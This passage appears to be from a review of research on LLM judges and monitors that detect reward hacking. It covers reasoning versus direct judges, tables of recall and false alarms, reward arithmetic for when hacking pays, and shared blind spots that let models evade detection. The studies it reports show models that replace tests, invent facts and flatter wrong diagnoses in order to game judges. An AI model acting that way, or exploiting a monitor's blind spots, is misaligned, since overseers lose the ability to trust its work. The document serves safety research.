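The prompt's wording is a more likely cause of the extra flags. It included instructions to look for any feature that could reduce safety or reliability, and "minor" was one of the severity levels. It also included instructions to be conservative and to report nothing if the evidence was insufficient, but false alarms mostly rose anyway. A fairer test of reasoning would use the same instructions in both conditions, except that one would require the evidence before the verdict.

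Training a monitor on examples of misbehaviour didn't solve the problem, because the monitor could do extremely well on the kind it was trained on and still miss another. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to recognise insecure code, the share of such cases it missed fell from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms. But the share of programs that gamed an evaluation and went undetected rose from 49% to 86%.

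### The same judge with and without reasoning

Wong and colleagues ran one judge, Qwen3-235B, in both modes on fixed sets of responses from two environments other than the coding one. In the medical environment, patients suggest a diagnosis, and the hack is to agree with a wrong one. In the biography environment, the reward gives extra weight to detail, and the hack is to invent facts. The judge scored each response from 0 to 10 for signs of reward hacking.

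| | Medical chat, off | Medical chat, on | Biographies, off | Biographies, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 0.694 | 0.665 | 0.658 | 0.642 |
| Recall | 14.1% | 14.1% | 29.4% | 23.5% |
| False-positive rate | 3.2% | 3.5% | 25.4% | 18.6% |

Reasoning made little difference to how well the judge detected hacks. The small drop in AUC on medical chat, with 1,015 responses, could be chance. The biography set has only 93 responses, about 34 of them hacks, and the difference in recall there comes from two hacks. The judge performed poorly both with and without reasoning. It gave the top score to so many honest biographies that no threshold could bring the false alarm rate down to the intended 5%.

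Both tasks depend heavily on facts that reasoning can't supply, and this judge saw neither the physician's answer nor the Wikipedia article that the environment used for checking. Reasoning would be more likely to help in the coding environment, where the judge can work through a program, but the published fixed-set results for that environment cover only judges that didn't reason.

### When the judge's verdict becomes a penalty

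Wong and colleagues compared reasoning and direct judges during training in the coding environment. A judge read each program that Qwen3-4B wrote, and the model lost three points for each one flagged, the same number it earned for a correct solution. Over the last 20 steps of training, reasoning improved the judge's accuracy when the judge was Qwen3-235B and reduced it when the judge was GLM 5.1.

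Wong and colleagues prompted the judges in both modes to look at what a program does and not to trust the accompanying explanations. To find out what misled the judges anyway, they had a language model list recurring traits of the programs and the surrounding text, then checked which traits correlated with wrong verdicts on hacks. Without reasoning, Qwen3-235B did slightly worse on hacks that came with a written explanation or with printed output that looked like testing. Models trained with penalties from this judge drifted towards outputs that it misjudged.

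Wong and colleagues report that, with reasoning, many of the traits that had misled Qwen3-235B misled it less or not at all. Their detailed results only partly support this. Of the five traits they list as correlated with errors, one no longer appears and one had a weaker effect. For the other three, including an explanation after the code, the correlation with errors at least roughly doubled. All of these correlations are small, at most 0.13 in size. Reasoning also strengthened some helpful correlations, as the judge became better at catching hacks whose comments admitted that the code was broken or kept changing plan.

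GLM 5.1 seems to have accepted justifications inside the code more readily when it reasoned. With reasoning, it did worse on hacks whose comments explained or defended replacing the tests. It also did badly on hacks with no explanation outside the code, which it had handled better without reasoning. Reasoning gives a judge more chances to expose a false justification but also more chances to accept it, and these two judges differed in which effect was stronger.

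This is limited evidence about reasoning judges in general. It comes from two judges and one small trained model in one environment, and the accuracy figures appear only in a chart.

### Why accuracy before training is a poor guide

On the fixed coding set, Qwen3-235B and GLM 5.1 performed almost equally well without reasoning. Qwen3-235B caught 67.3% of hacks with 3.5% false alarms, and GLM 5.1 caught 67.0% with 4.2%. Yet models trained under GLM 5.1's penalties solved 19.4% of the test problems honestly, while those trained under Qwen3-235B's solved 12.7%, hardly more than before training.

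A fixed test measures a judge's average accuracy on hacks from a model that wasn't trained against that judge. Training reinforces whatever earns the most reward, so the kinds of hack a judge consistently misses matter more than its average accuracy. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of hack. One judge catches a random 90% of each kind, while another catches every hack of nine kinds and none of the tenth. Both have 90% recall on the fixed test, but a model trained against the second judge will shift to the tenth kind, and that judge's recall will fall to zero.

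Wong and colleagues tested this idea with artificial monitors that took the correct label and reversed it at random some of the time. Because the errors followed no pattern, the model could not learn to exploit them. Artificial monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was similar or higher.

The rewards show how much recall a penalty needs. A successful hack earns 3.5 points, including half a point for code that compiles. When hacking began to spread, the model was solving about 35% of problems honestly. If r is the judge's recall and f its false-positive rate, the average rewards are:

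hacking: 3.5 − 3r

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 3f = 1.55 − 3f

With the 90% artificial monitor, hacking earns a reward of 0.80 and an honest attempt earns 1.25. In general, an honest attempt earns more than hacking only if r − f is greater than 0.65. On the fixed set, r − f was 0.64 for Qwen3-235B, so this monitor started almost exactly at the break-even point. Any new way of writing a hack that it caught less often would have made hacking the more rewarding choice.

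Switching judges may not help, because judges share blind spots. In three of the runs judged by Qwen3-235B, that judge's accuracy fell by 43% during training. The accuracy of three other judges on the same programs fell by 30% to 34%, although the model had never trained against them.

### A reasoning judge that rewarded the wrong thing

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, found a larger difference between reasoning and direct judges when they were used to train other models. Its judges had the more general task of scoring how good an answer is. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b as a reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these small judges gave only a score, while others reasoned first. The researchers then used each small judge to train other models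 and had the reference judge score the results. The table gives each small judge's agreement with the reference on a fixed test, where 100 is perfect, and how the reference judge's scores changed during training.

| Small judge | Agreement on the fixed test | Reference scores during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, direct, with a rubric | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
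| 8B, reasoning, without the reference's reasoning to learn from | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the reference's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the reference's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The fixed test again did not predict which judges would work in training. The 4B reasoning judge was one of only two that worked, despite having the lowest agreement in the table, while the direct judge with a rubric had the highest agreement and failed. Reasoning alone wasn't enough, since the 8B judge that learned to reason without the reference's examples also failed. Among judges trained on those examples, those that reasoned longer gave better results.

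But when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the trained model had learned a way of writing that the reference judge scored too highly. Repeated changes to the judge's prompt did not fix this. The same outputs misled GPT-4.1 on a separate benchmark, where a trained 8B model outranked much stronger ones on creative writing. The reasoning judges had passed on the reference judge's preferences, including its mistakes. They prevented the crude reward hacking that the direct judges allowed, but the model learned a kind that was harder to detect.

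A monitor that doesn't write any reasoning can also stay reliable during training. *HACKTRACE* (2026) describes one that reads a coding agent's internal states, takes 8 milliseconds, and stayed accurate when its verdicts were used as a training penalty. Wong and colleagues found that such monitors mostly failed to stop reward hacking when trained on general examples of deception, but one trained on hacks from the same environment suppressed it.
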